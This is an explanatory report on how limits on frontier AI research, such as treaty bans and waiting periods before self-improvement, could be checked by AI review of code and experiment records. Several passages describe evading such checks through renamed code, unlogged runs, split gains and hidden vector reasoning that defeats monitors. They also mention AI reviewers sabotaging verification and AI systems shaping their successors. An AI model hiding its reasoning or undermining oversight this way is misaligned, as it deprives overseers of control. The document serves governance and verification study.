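# Verifying Limits on AI Research by Automated Review of Code and Experiments

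## Why anyone would limit AI research, and why code review is proposed as the check

A limit on AI research is a rule under which states or companies agree to stop or slow certain kinds of work, or allow it to be monitored. The work might include inventing better training methods or using AI systems to design their own successors. Each party wants evidence that the others are keeping the rule, but research is hard to observe from outside. One proposal is to have an AI system read a developer's source code, experiment records and research documents and report whether they appear to comply with the agreement. By early December 2026 no states had announced an agreement of this kind, so the subject consists mostly of proposals, along with some working technology that companies built for other purposes.

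Much of the case for limiting AI research rests on fear of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, drafted a treaty against it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They hold that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values and that building one too early could end in human extinction. They worry in particular about automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better ones. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a more capable successor, and the process could run faster than people can supervise it.

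How near that is remains in dispute. Michael Sellitto, who heads Asia-Pacific policy at the AI developer Anthropic, told a conference on 3 December 2026 that the company's Claude models led almost none of the work of building a new model at the start of the year, 3 per cent by March and 26 per cent by August. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), he thought that models might train the next generation with no human oversight as early as 2027, and called this "extremely dangerous". The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders have little data to check them against. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting by the leading developers on how much of their research AI now does, and no disclosed system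 that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The usual argument against a developer stopping alone, even if it takes the danger seriously, is that its competitors would press ahead. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy earlier in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone in those circumstances "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Scher and colleagues make the same point about countries. They guess that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would buy perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. So a limit has to bind rivals, and rivals who distrust one another will want to check that the others are complying.

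### Chips, data and algorithms

AI progress has three main inputs: the chips that do the computing, the data a system learns from, and the algorithms, or methods, by which it learns and runs. Chips are the easiest to police because they are expensive and specialised, a handful of companies make the best ones, and a leading model needs thousands of them. The MIRI draft therefore starts with chips. It bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and requires approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside a monitored facility.

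Such a rule caps the computing that goes into a model but not the model's ability, because better algorithms and better data get more from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their upper threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A developer could then train a model as capable as R1 at the threshold after two years, and with a quarter of the permitted amount after four, without breaking the rule on chips.

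On present evidence, the chip rule would miss much of the research that yields those better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by the draft's first author, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The draft treaty begins to monitor training at ten times that much compute, and it lets anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored. At the draft's 2025 prices, the hardware would cost about $250,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

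This is why the draft treaty adds a rule about research itself. It separates prohibited research, which nobody may do, from controlled research, which people may do only under monitoring because it is close to the prohibited kind. Drawing the exact line is a hard drafting problem, which Scher leaves open.

One argument for relying mainly on chip monitoring is that many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Scher cites 2025 work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most consequential innovations bring a different benefit at large scale than at small. Anyone trying to push the frontier would therefore eventually have to run large experiments, which are easier to detect. If a shortage of chips tightly constrains research, verification can rely mostly on monitoring chips, with code review as a supplement. If it does not, verification depends much more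 on reviewing code and records. Published estimates of the constraint differ, and the question remains publicly unsettled.

### How an idea becomes a training run

Whether reading records can help depends on what AI researchers write down in a normal week. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training would let the model learn more from each operation.

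A research idea may leave almost no record beyond a line in a notebook, a message to a colleague or a question typed to an AI assistant. The first firm record appears when the researcher changes the code. A project's source code is called its codebase, and each recorded change to it is a commit. For each commit, version-control software stores the lines added and removed, the author's name, the time, a short description and a link to the previous commit. If a colleague or an automated tool reviews the change before it joins the main codebase, the review comments are usually kept as well.

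The researcher next tries the idea in small runs. A run is one execution of training or test code, here perhaps a few hours on a few chips. The researcher typically launches at least two, one with the old rule and one with the new, and keeps everything else the same. Software called an experiment tracker stores each run's settings and code version, and records the results as they arrive. These paired runs look very different from answering customers' queries, and a reader of the tracker can often work out what question the researcher was asking even if nobody wrote it down. Most ideas are dropped at this stage, but their records remain unless somebody deletes them.

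If an idea works in small runs, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger model sizes to see whether the gain grows, holds or disappears. These runs need a share of a cluster, so the software that assigns chips to jobs also records how many chips each job used, for how long and on whose account. Finally, the change may enter a full training run on thousands of chips for weeks. By then there are saved copies of the model, long logs, test reports and a team of people who know about the change.

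An idea thus leaves more evidence as it is developed, and little at the beginning, where much of the inventing happens. Scher observes that researchers often leave a paper trail because they benefit from recording their ideas and experiments. But they keep these records for their own convenience. A researcher who rents a machine privately and keeps a separate copy of the code can do off-record research that doesn't appear in the records a reviewer sees.

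Automating AI research makes it easier to monitor in some ways and harder in others. When an AI system does the research, more of the thinking exists as text, because the system's instructions, intermediate reasoning and commands all pass through a computer that could log them. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy running on a few chips is much harder to find than a human expert. Human experts at the frontier are also few, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

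### Who checks whom, and what a reviewer would have to do

A research limit would involve the states that sign it, the developers who work under their laws, and a verification authority, whose inspectors would check compliance on the states' behalf. Organisations whose ordinary work resembles prohibited research, called declared organisations, would declare themselves to the authority and accept monitoring. Declared chips are those that the authority knows of and may monitor.

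Inspectors could read the code themselves. There is a loose precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspection would be harder at an AI developer because there is so much code to read, especially now that AI systems write so much of it. The code also contains the developer's most valuable trade secrets, and neither the developer nor its government will readily open it to officials from a rival country.

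Scher proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at a declared organisation, and perhaps experiment logs and research documents too. It would report only what bears on compliance, such as a finding that a certain file implements a novel training algorithm. The inspectors would never see the file unless something called for a closer look. Software companies already use automated checkers routinely, and AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot are spreading. These look for bugs and security holes, but Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them to look for breaches of an agreement. That is so far only a guess, though a reasonable one.

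Whether this would work depends on how well the AI reviewer can tell prohibited work from permitted work in the records, and on whether the records contain all the work. Suppose, for illustration, that the records cover 60 per cent of an organisation's prohibited work and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the prohibited work it reads. It then catches 54 per cent of the total. Improving the reviewer until it catches 99 per cent raises the total only to about 59 per cent, whereas extending the records to cover 90 per cent of the prohibited work, with the original reviewer, raises it to 81 per cent. A deliberate violator will also take care to keep prohibited work out of the records.

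Scher raises both difficulties himself. Outside inspectors would need a way to confirm that the right review happens every time it should. They would also need good reason to believe that the reviewing system is skilled enough, that nobody can trick it with cleverly written input, and that it is not trying to sabotage verification.

### The catalogue of alternatives

AI-assisted code review is one of 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, which he built around three kinds of violator. The most formidable is a covert state project with strong security and secret data centres, whose existence the authority may not suspect. The other two are established developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which are highly competent and generally law-abiding, and rogue academics and researchers with few resources, whom he expects to progress slowly unless they find a wholly new approach.

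| Group of mechanisms | Number | Examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Someone finding or betraying the project |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, record-keeping | The organisation showing all its work |
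| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for novel methods, monitoring what AI models read and write | The authority knowing where the chips are |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping research-capable models and secret algorithms from spreading | Good security at the developers |

Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits, without testing them against one another. Code review ranks first among the twelve for declared organisations. Five of the 28 mechanisms, including researcher education and all three non-proliferation measures, are not verification in the ordinary sense, but he includes them because they would still make the parties more confident.

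For declared organisations, he favours automated methods, chiefly code review and monitoring what AI models are doing, with human inspectors stepping in only when something looks wrong. For covert projects, he puts most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence services. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a violator could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that think up new ones. The timing of an agreement matters because a secret project needs rare human experts as well as chips until AI systems can do AI research well, and only chips after that.

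Code review might still detect secret research when its results are used to train a large model. A small hidden cluster is enough to find a better algorithm but not to train a leading model with it, and the big clusters will probably be declared. Reviewers could look for unpublished methods in the code of large training runs on those clusters. A state with a large secret data centre would escape this check.

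Scher also expects a legal ban to greatly reduce the research before any code is reviewed. He guesses informally that it would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, a determined state project would probably be part of the remaining effort. In the end, he is uncertain how easy verification would be.

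### Calls for limits and the state of diplomacy

The idea moved from think tanks towards the centre of politics during the second half of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Signing did not commit the signatories' employers to slow down. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help launch a new initiative on AI safety risks. Fortune (2026) discussed the statement alongside research Anthropic published in June, in which the company argued that the world lacked the tools to pace AI's acceleration deliberately.

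In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately, until research has made it safe. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which made a similar plea to governments. By 28 September, a group of heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Responding in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, a statement for the campaigning Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) welcomed world leaders' support for an international governance institution and asked for more investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

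Those two governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communication about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would tell the other. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that the dialogue includes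 no commitment to slow AI development. These accounts mention no provision for either government to inspect the other's code.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and a dispute over American chip restrictions continued. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. President Trump said on the same trip that he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" AI.

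On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Charter" on keeping AI under human control. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the plan covers human intervention, incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. It does not aim to stop AI development, and it remains a British proposal.

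The most concrete proposal came from Anthropic's Amodei, who, also on 30 November, called for a law imposing a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to build a more capable one. He said that Anthropic had already delayed its next model by at least six weeks for extra security measures, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Twelve days earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published critics' objections to the company's general course in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily committed to wait 14 days between training one model and using it to train the next. The evidence that it has done so is in its internal records of when a new model first wrote code or launched experiments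 for its successor. On 3 December, Sellitto acknowledged that the rule would need a means of verification.

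## Writing a limit that can be checked

An AI reviewer compares records with a rule, so the difficulty of its job depends partly on the rule's wording. It can check Anthropic's 14-day rule largely from the dates in a log. Under a ban on "dangerous AI research", two honest inspectors could read the same file and disagree about whether the work was dangerous.

Drafters can describe the research they want to limit by its effect, its method, the AI system that does it or its quantity. In the earlier example, a researcher tries out a new training method in paired runs. Under a limit on effects, the reviewer has to work out whether the method makes models more capable or cheaper to train. Under a limit on methods, it checks whether the technique is on a list. Under a limit on who does the work, it checks whether an AI system wrote the change and how new that system was. Under a limit on quantity,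 it adds up the chip time of the runs and doesn't need to understand the change.

### Limits on what the research achieves

MIRI's draft treaty relies mostly on effects. Its Article VIII, which covers research, exists in two published versions. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, on the website of a 2025 book that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, restricts five categories of research:

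1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable ones, which another article defines) that would improve the models' capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use;
2. distributed or decentralised training methods, and training methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware;
3. research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in the manufacture of AI-relevant chips or their components;
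5. the design of more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

The version in the paper by Scher and colleagues has four categories and is narrower. It has no separate category for AI other than machine learning, and it restricts research on either only if the work would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. A better training method is restricted if it would "significantly" raise capabilities towards that level or "dramatically" cut the computing required. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

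Both versions assign the sorting to a Research Controls division inside the verification authority, to which every party sends a representative. The division classes each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited ("Banned" in the website version), but the article gives no starting list for either class. States must open controlled research on their territory to the division's review. The division can interpret the categories and the boundary between controlled and prohibited work. Following a procedure in Article III, it can also change both when conditions change or when a researcher, an organisation or a state asks. The reviewer's instructions would therefore change over time, and it would have to judge each commit by the rules in force on that day.

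The best evidence that an effect-based rule was breached is usually a pair of runs. Suppose the experiment tracker shows that the old training method needed 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needed 3 × 10²⁰, a quarter less. That is enough to breach the website version, which counts any gain in efficiency. Under the paper's version, the reviewer has to decide whether a quarter is "dramatic", because the article gives no number.

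A numerical limit would help, but it would also give developers a figure to stay under. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. One invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2, or around two years' progress. But ten improvements that each save a little over 10 per cent can together cut it threefold, if their gains multiply. A reviewer that checked each commit separately against a 25 per cent threshold would pass all ten.

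A rule against improvements is also hard to apply because nobody knows an idea's effect before trying it, and most ideas fail. Read literally, the rule does not cover failed ideas, even though testing them is exactly the work the drafters wanted to stop. To catch these attempts, the reviewer would have to infer their purpose from notes, run names and the researcher's choice of comparisons. Even after a successful small run, the reviewer would have to forecast the effect at larger scale, where some gains shrink and others grow, and the developer could reasonably dispute the forecast.

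The website version also covers a lot of ordinary work. "Efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" includes a change that speeds up answers to customers' questions and a bug fix that stops a cluster from wasting a tenth of its time. A developer that only ran existing products would breach the limit every week. The paper's version excludes most of this work, but the reviewer has to decide what counts as "significantly" and "dramatically".

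Checking the two hardware categories requires different records, such as chip designs and factory process data, and a reviewer of training code would see little of either. Scher and colleagues include these categories partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

Some proposals go further and limit the danger itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for American regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that independent assessors might hold each company below, for example, a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month, which would still allow a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. They consider this kind of rule ideal because it would let a company choose the cheapest way to be safe, including slower but safer algorithms. They concede that risk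 assessment is subjective, which would make the rule less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. An AI reviewer could supply evidence to such an assessor, but it couldn't determine the level of risk from a codebase.

### Limits on named methods

Reviewers have much less to forecast when a limit names a specific technique. MIRI's draft treaty names decentralised training, in which chips at many separate sites train one model together, because it could undermine another part of the treaty. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' queries does, so inspectors could link chips with slow cables and be fairly confident that nobody was training a large model on them. A method that trained well over slow cables would defeat this check and let a developer spread a large run over many small clusters.

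Training designed for slow connections leaves fairly specific signs in the code. In ordinary training on many chips, the chips exchange their proposed changes to the model after every step. With slow connections, each site typically trains its own copy for many steps, perhaps hundreds, and then exchanges a compressed summary of what changed. A reviewer would look for a loop that takes many local steps before any exchange, routines that compress the updates, and code that handles a site dropping out. The run's settings would show how often the sites communicate. If the rule set a limit for that interval, the reviewer would need very little judgement.

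Engineers use "distributed training" for almost any training on more than one chip, so the website version, read literally, covers the training of nearly every large model, even in a single building. It also covers federated learning, which hospitals can use to train a shared model without pooling patient records. The paper's version is narrower. It restricts only methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are specifically optimised to evade the treaty's thresholds. This version is less simple to apply, because it requires judging a method's effect and purpose.

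An agreement could name an architecture, meaning a model's internal design, in the same way. For example, it could hypothetically ban models that reason in internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent the model's working state and that people can't read directly. Current reasoning models write many of their intermediate steps as text, which a monitor can read, although the text may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer. A state worried about losing that text might want such a ban.

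A model produces text in a loop. The software takes the model's state, chooses a token (a word or part of a word), turns that token back into numbers and feeds it in as the next input. A model that reasons in vectors skips the choice and feeds the state straight back. In simplified code:

```
# reasoning in text
state = model(x)
token = choose(state)
x = embed(token)

# reasoning in vectors
state = model(x)
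x = state
```

The difference is a couple of lines of code. Confirming evidence would be in the training code, which would have to backpropagate through several of these textless steps at once.

Calling the vector "memory" or "summary" would fool a reviewer that searched for suspicious names, but not one that traced what the loop passes back. Hybrid designs are much harder to deal with. A model might write one token after every ten vector steps, or feed back a weighted blend of several tokens that corresponds to no particular word. It might also repeat some of its internal layers many times before writing each token, so that much more of its reasoning is hidden even though nothing unusual passes around the loop. A model that wrote its reasoning in a private code would comply with a rule requiring text, but its monitors would be no better off.

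A definition wide enough to cover the hybrids also covers ordinary systems. Standard language models already keep vectors from earlier tokens in a cache to avoid computing them again. Models that accept pictures receive them as vectors, and some methods of speeding up text generation use the main model's vectors to guess several tokens ahead. A ban on "passing vectors between steps" would prohibit almost every language model in use. Drafters might do better to cap the amount of computing between one readable token and the next. The reviewer could calculate that amount from the code, though someone would have to choose the cap, and a general increase in model size might make it obsolete.

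Scher and colleagues propose the opposite kind of list for the training runs that their treaty allows under monitoring. Inspectors would check that these runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of restricted research. This is a much better rule for an AI reviewer, which only has to notice that a component isn't on the list, not recognise a dangerous invention or predict its effects. Developers also couldn't get a method past the check by renaming it. However, the rule would burden honest developers, who would need approval for every harmless new method, including some repairs. The whitelist also wouldn't cover experiments below the monitoring threshold, where researchers develop many of their new methods.

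### Limits on which models may do the research

The proposals for a waiting period restrict which AI systems may do research and put few limits on its content. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. One of his five principles for legislation is to set speed limits on self-improvement. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

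Amodei's argument for a waiting period starts from the fact that self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have for years used AI models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, while a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between these extremes. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a hostile response by a Swedish mathematical statistician, reproduces the key passages.

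Anthropic's 14-day rule covers each model that advances the frontier and bars only research aimed at improving future models. Models that Anthropic has judged safe for internal use will still do security and safety research during the 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period.

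Lifland and colleagues had proposed a much longer wait in August. Their best guess was that companies should wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI R&D. They argue that this would slow the cycle of self-improvement and delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or shape the next model to suit themselves. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, deals more closely with how to check that companies have waited.

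| Proposal | Length of the wait | What the wait blocks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule | 14 days after training | Research aimed at improving future models; safety work exempt | Voluntary |
| Amodei's legal wait | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it | Use of a significantly more capable model to enhance future frontier models | Proposed |
| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps 9 months after training | Use of the model for AI R&D | Proposed |
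| annawang | 10 days after filing a hash, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Proposed |

For all four, the main evidence is a log of which model did which job, and when. The codebase is less useful because a researcher could ask a new model for advice in a chat window and type the answer into the code, and the commit would carry only the researcher's name. The model's usage log would still show the conversation. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company did this for security, but if a new model could run only on such a cluster, the cluster's access records would also be a good place to look for a breach of the limit.

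Outsiders currently can't inspect the records needed to check such limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log. It makes a similar complaint about the delay to Anthropic's next model, since nobody outside the company saw the original date. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. False statements there carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe that a delay happened, but the evidence is still the company's word.

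annawang's proposal gives an outsider at least one of the dates. A developer regularly saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, while training it. Under the proposal, the developer would send an auditor the hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use, meaning a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, yet the fingerprint doesn't reveal them. The filing starts the clock, and until it runs out the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. An auditor who later found a model at work on research could compare its fingerprint and date with the filings. For this, the auditor would need some trustworthy way to compute the fingerprint on the developer's machines, because a developer breaking the rule could simply leave the checkpoint unfiled.

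To stop developers from avoiding the rule through a series of small gains, the proposal compares each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than that model. Somebody still has to measure capability and decide what "substantially" means. annawang would let the developer continue training the checkpoint during the wait, partly because a ban on further training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with one incident.

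How much judgement is needed depends mainly on what the wait blocks. Anthropic's version requires someone to decide whether a job was aimed at capabilities or at safety. Tech Trenches notes that the company draws this line itself, and a reviewer probably could not always tell the two apart. Lifland and colleagues write that auditors would need to classify the interactions in which AI systems automate AI R&D. annawang's version needs less classification because it permits only safety testing. But it would also stop a developer from using a new model to answer customer emails or fix its payroll software, while Anthropic's version would interfere with little ordinary work.

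Even a perfectly checked wait might not slow progress very much, because research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waits to the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take it over. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They compare this with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might add. Häggström makes a cruder estimate that 14-day waits would delay losing control by 84 days, assuming that it is six model generations away and that nothing progresses during the waits. The simulation's results depend on assumptions about automated research for which there is little evidence, but it is hard to dispute that research would continue during a wait, since the previous model is only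 slightly worse and is legal to use.

### Limits on how much research there is

A rule is easiest to write and check when it sets a quantity. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government require each company to use at least, say, 70 per cent of its computing to run models for outside customers (external inference) and at least 25 per cent for safety research done in the open. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, including capabilities research. Requiring 100 per cent for customers would amount to a temporary pause, which they regard as the simplest option to put in place quickly.

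To check the shares, auditors with extensive access inside the companies would examine how the companies used their chip time. They could use billing records, network traffic and the software that assigns chips to jobs. A reviewer would need to recognise the kind of job, which is much easier than judging whether an idea was new or important.

The rule for the safety share does not even require deciding what counts as safety. A company could run whatever it liked on that 25 per cent, but it would have to publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. Lifland and colleagues argue that a company would hesitate to advance its capabilities there, because its competitors would see how it had done so, and that egregious violations would be easy to notice. The rule would work less well for safety research that is dangerous to publish, such as detailed methods for breaking a model's safeguards,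 so the exceptions would have to cover this.

A small percentage of a large company's chips can still support a lot of research. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could use 5,000 for research under the 5 per cent limit. It could then run more than 600 experiments at once on 8 chips each, and 8 chips were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. If the company doubled its chips, its allowance would also double. An absolute cap would avoid that, but it would restrict the largest companies more, and they would probably oppose it.

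A company could also do research while serving customers, by answering half of its users with the current software and half with a faster method and comparing the two. The chip time would count as external inference, even though the company also used it for research. A reviewer would have to read the serving code to notice, so a quantity rule doesn't entirely remove the need for code review. The rule would also restrict a company that builds specialised medical models and has few outside customers, even if none of its work had any bearing on superintelligence.

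Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the capabilities of companies' best models, including those they use only internally, and adjust the required shares accordingly. If capabilities rose too fast, the government could raise the customers' share. This is a more practical use of effects than Article VIII's, because testing a finished model is easier than predicting what one commit will contribute to it. But the test comes only after the company has made the advance.

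Drafters might instead cap the share of research that AI systems do, but it would be hard to decide what to count. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments in a month, and an AI system writes the code for 90, chooses the settings for 50 and proposes the question for 10. The automated share is 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on which task is counted. A company could also lower only the reported share by having a person approve each suggestion with a click.

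Even with a company's cooperation, the best available measurements are rough. According to Tech Trenches, the nonprofit METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR called the evidence it collected from staff very hard to interpret. An inspector would have trouble proving a breach of a 30 per cent cap from data like these.

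### Narrow rules and broad ones

The four kinds of wording fail in different ways, as the table shows.

| Limit by | Evidence of a breach | Judgement the reviewer needs | Permitted work caught by mistake | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Paired runs that show a gain; notes that show the aim | High: size of the gain, whether it lasts at scale, purpose of failed attempts | Bug fixes, faster service for customers, better data cleaning | Many small gains |
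| Method | Particular loops and settings in the code | Low for a precise definition, higher for hybrids | Federated learning, models that accept images | A variant outside the definition |
| Which model does the work | Dates, model fingerprints and usage logs | Low for dates, high for the purpose of a job | Routine office and product work, if the wait blocks all internal use | The previous model, or unlogged use |
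| Quantity | Records of chip time | Low for computing, high for the automated share | Specialised AI, internal services | Small experiments, or tests on customers |

A narrow rule is easy to check because its drafters have already made most of the judgments, but a violator can also see exactly how to evade it. For example, a rule against exchanging updates less often than every 100 steps permits an interval of 99. A broad rule is harder to evade, but it leaves those judgments to the reviewer, and many of the people flagged will be doing ordinary work.

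Scher and colleagues describe precedents for both broad and narrow limits. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons from the moment anyone produced it, unless a new commission made an exception. A private researcher could therefore create a nuclear secret by accident, and whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. The government took a magazine, *The Progressive*, to court in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. American export rules treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, which held back its use by private companies. The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering took the narrower course, with voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

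The nuclear example suggests that a broad rule needs an office that answers questions every day. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration does this for nuclear secrets, and the Research Controls division would do it for AI research. A researcher unsure about a new method could ask before running it. Each answer would also give an AI reviewer an example of what the rule allows or forbids. If the division took months to reply, developers would either stop useful work or guess at the answer.

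Article VIII is also meant to stop projects from evading the ban by splitting work across countries. A company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, so the draft forbids states from assisting prohibited research in any way, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. But under this rule a university lecture could be a breach, and reviewers of a company's code would not see it.

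The division could use both kinds of wording by defining controlled research broadly, by effect, and prohibited research narrowly, by named methods, dates or amounts. An error in the broad definition would then mean some extra monitoring and paperwork for a developer, whereas an error in the narrow one could lead to penalties. By monitoring the broad category, the division would also learn of new methods as they appeared and could add the dangerous ones to the narrow list. A developer might still use each new method for a few months first. If efficiency tripled every year, a four-month delay on every addition would be equivalent to a gain of about 40 per cent, so the speed of the division's decisions would matter as much as its definitions.

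## Obtaining complete records of code and experiments

An AI reviewer can apply a limit only to the records it receives, however precise the limit is. Those records must be complete and accurate, so the archived code must be the code that ran on the chips. Developers already keep most of the records a reviewer would need, but they keep them in separate systems, and their staff can often edit or delete the records or bypass the systems.

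### The records and how they fit together

Scher lists code changes, meeting notes and records of computing work among the documents that a high-risk organisation might have to keep and show inspectors on request. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, requiring states to declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records. A reviewer of AI research would want six kinds of record.

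| Record | What it shows that the others do not | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | The exact method, and who changed it and when | Whether anybody ran the code |
| Experiment tracker | Settings, results and which runs the researcher compared | Runs launched with tracking switched off |
| Job-scheduler logs | Which chips worked, for how long and on whose account | What the job computed |
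| Model registry | Which models exist, which run produced each and where each is in use | Experiments that left no saved model |
| AI agents' transcripts | Ideas and plans that never reached the code | Work by people, and by agents on other machines |
| Research documents | Why a team did the work and what it hoped to find | Anything people only said aloud |

The scheduler's logs are the best protection against missing runs. A researcher's own code usually sends results to the experiment tracker, so deleting a line or two is enough to keep a run out of it. On a shared cluster, however, researchers normally have to get chips through the scheduler. But its logs contain very little about the research itself.

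A model registry, or catalogue of trained models, is most useful for checking a waiting period, because it can show when a model finished training and which earlier model it started from. Transcripts show what an agent considered and dropped. If an agent considers five changes to a training method and tries one, the transcript shows the four that are missing from the code history.

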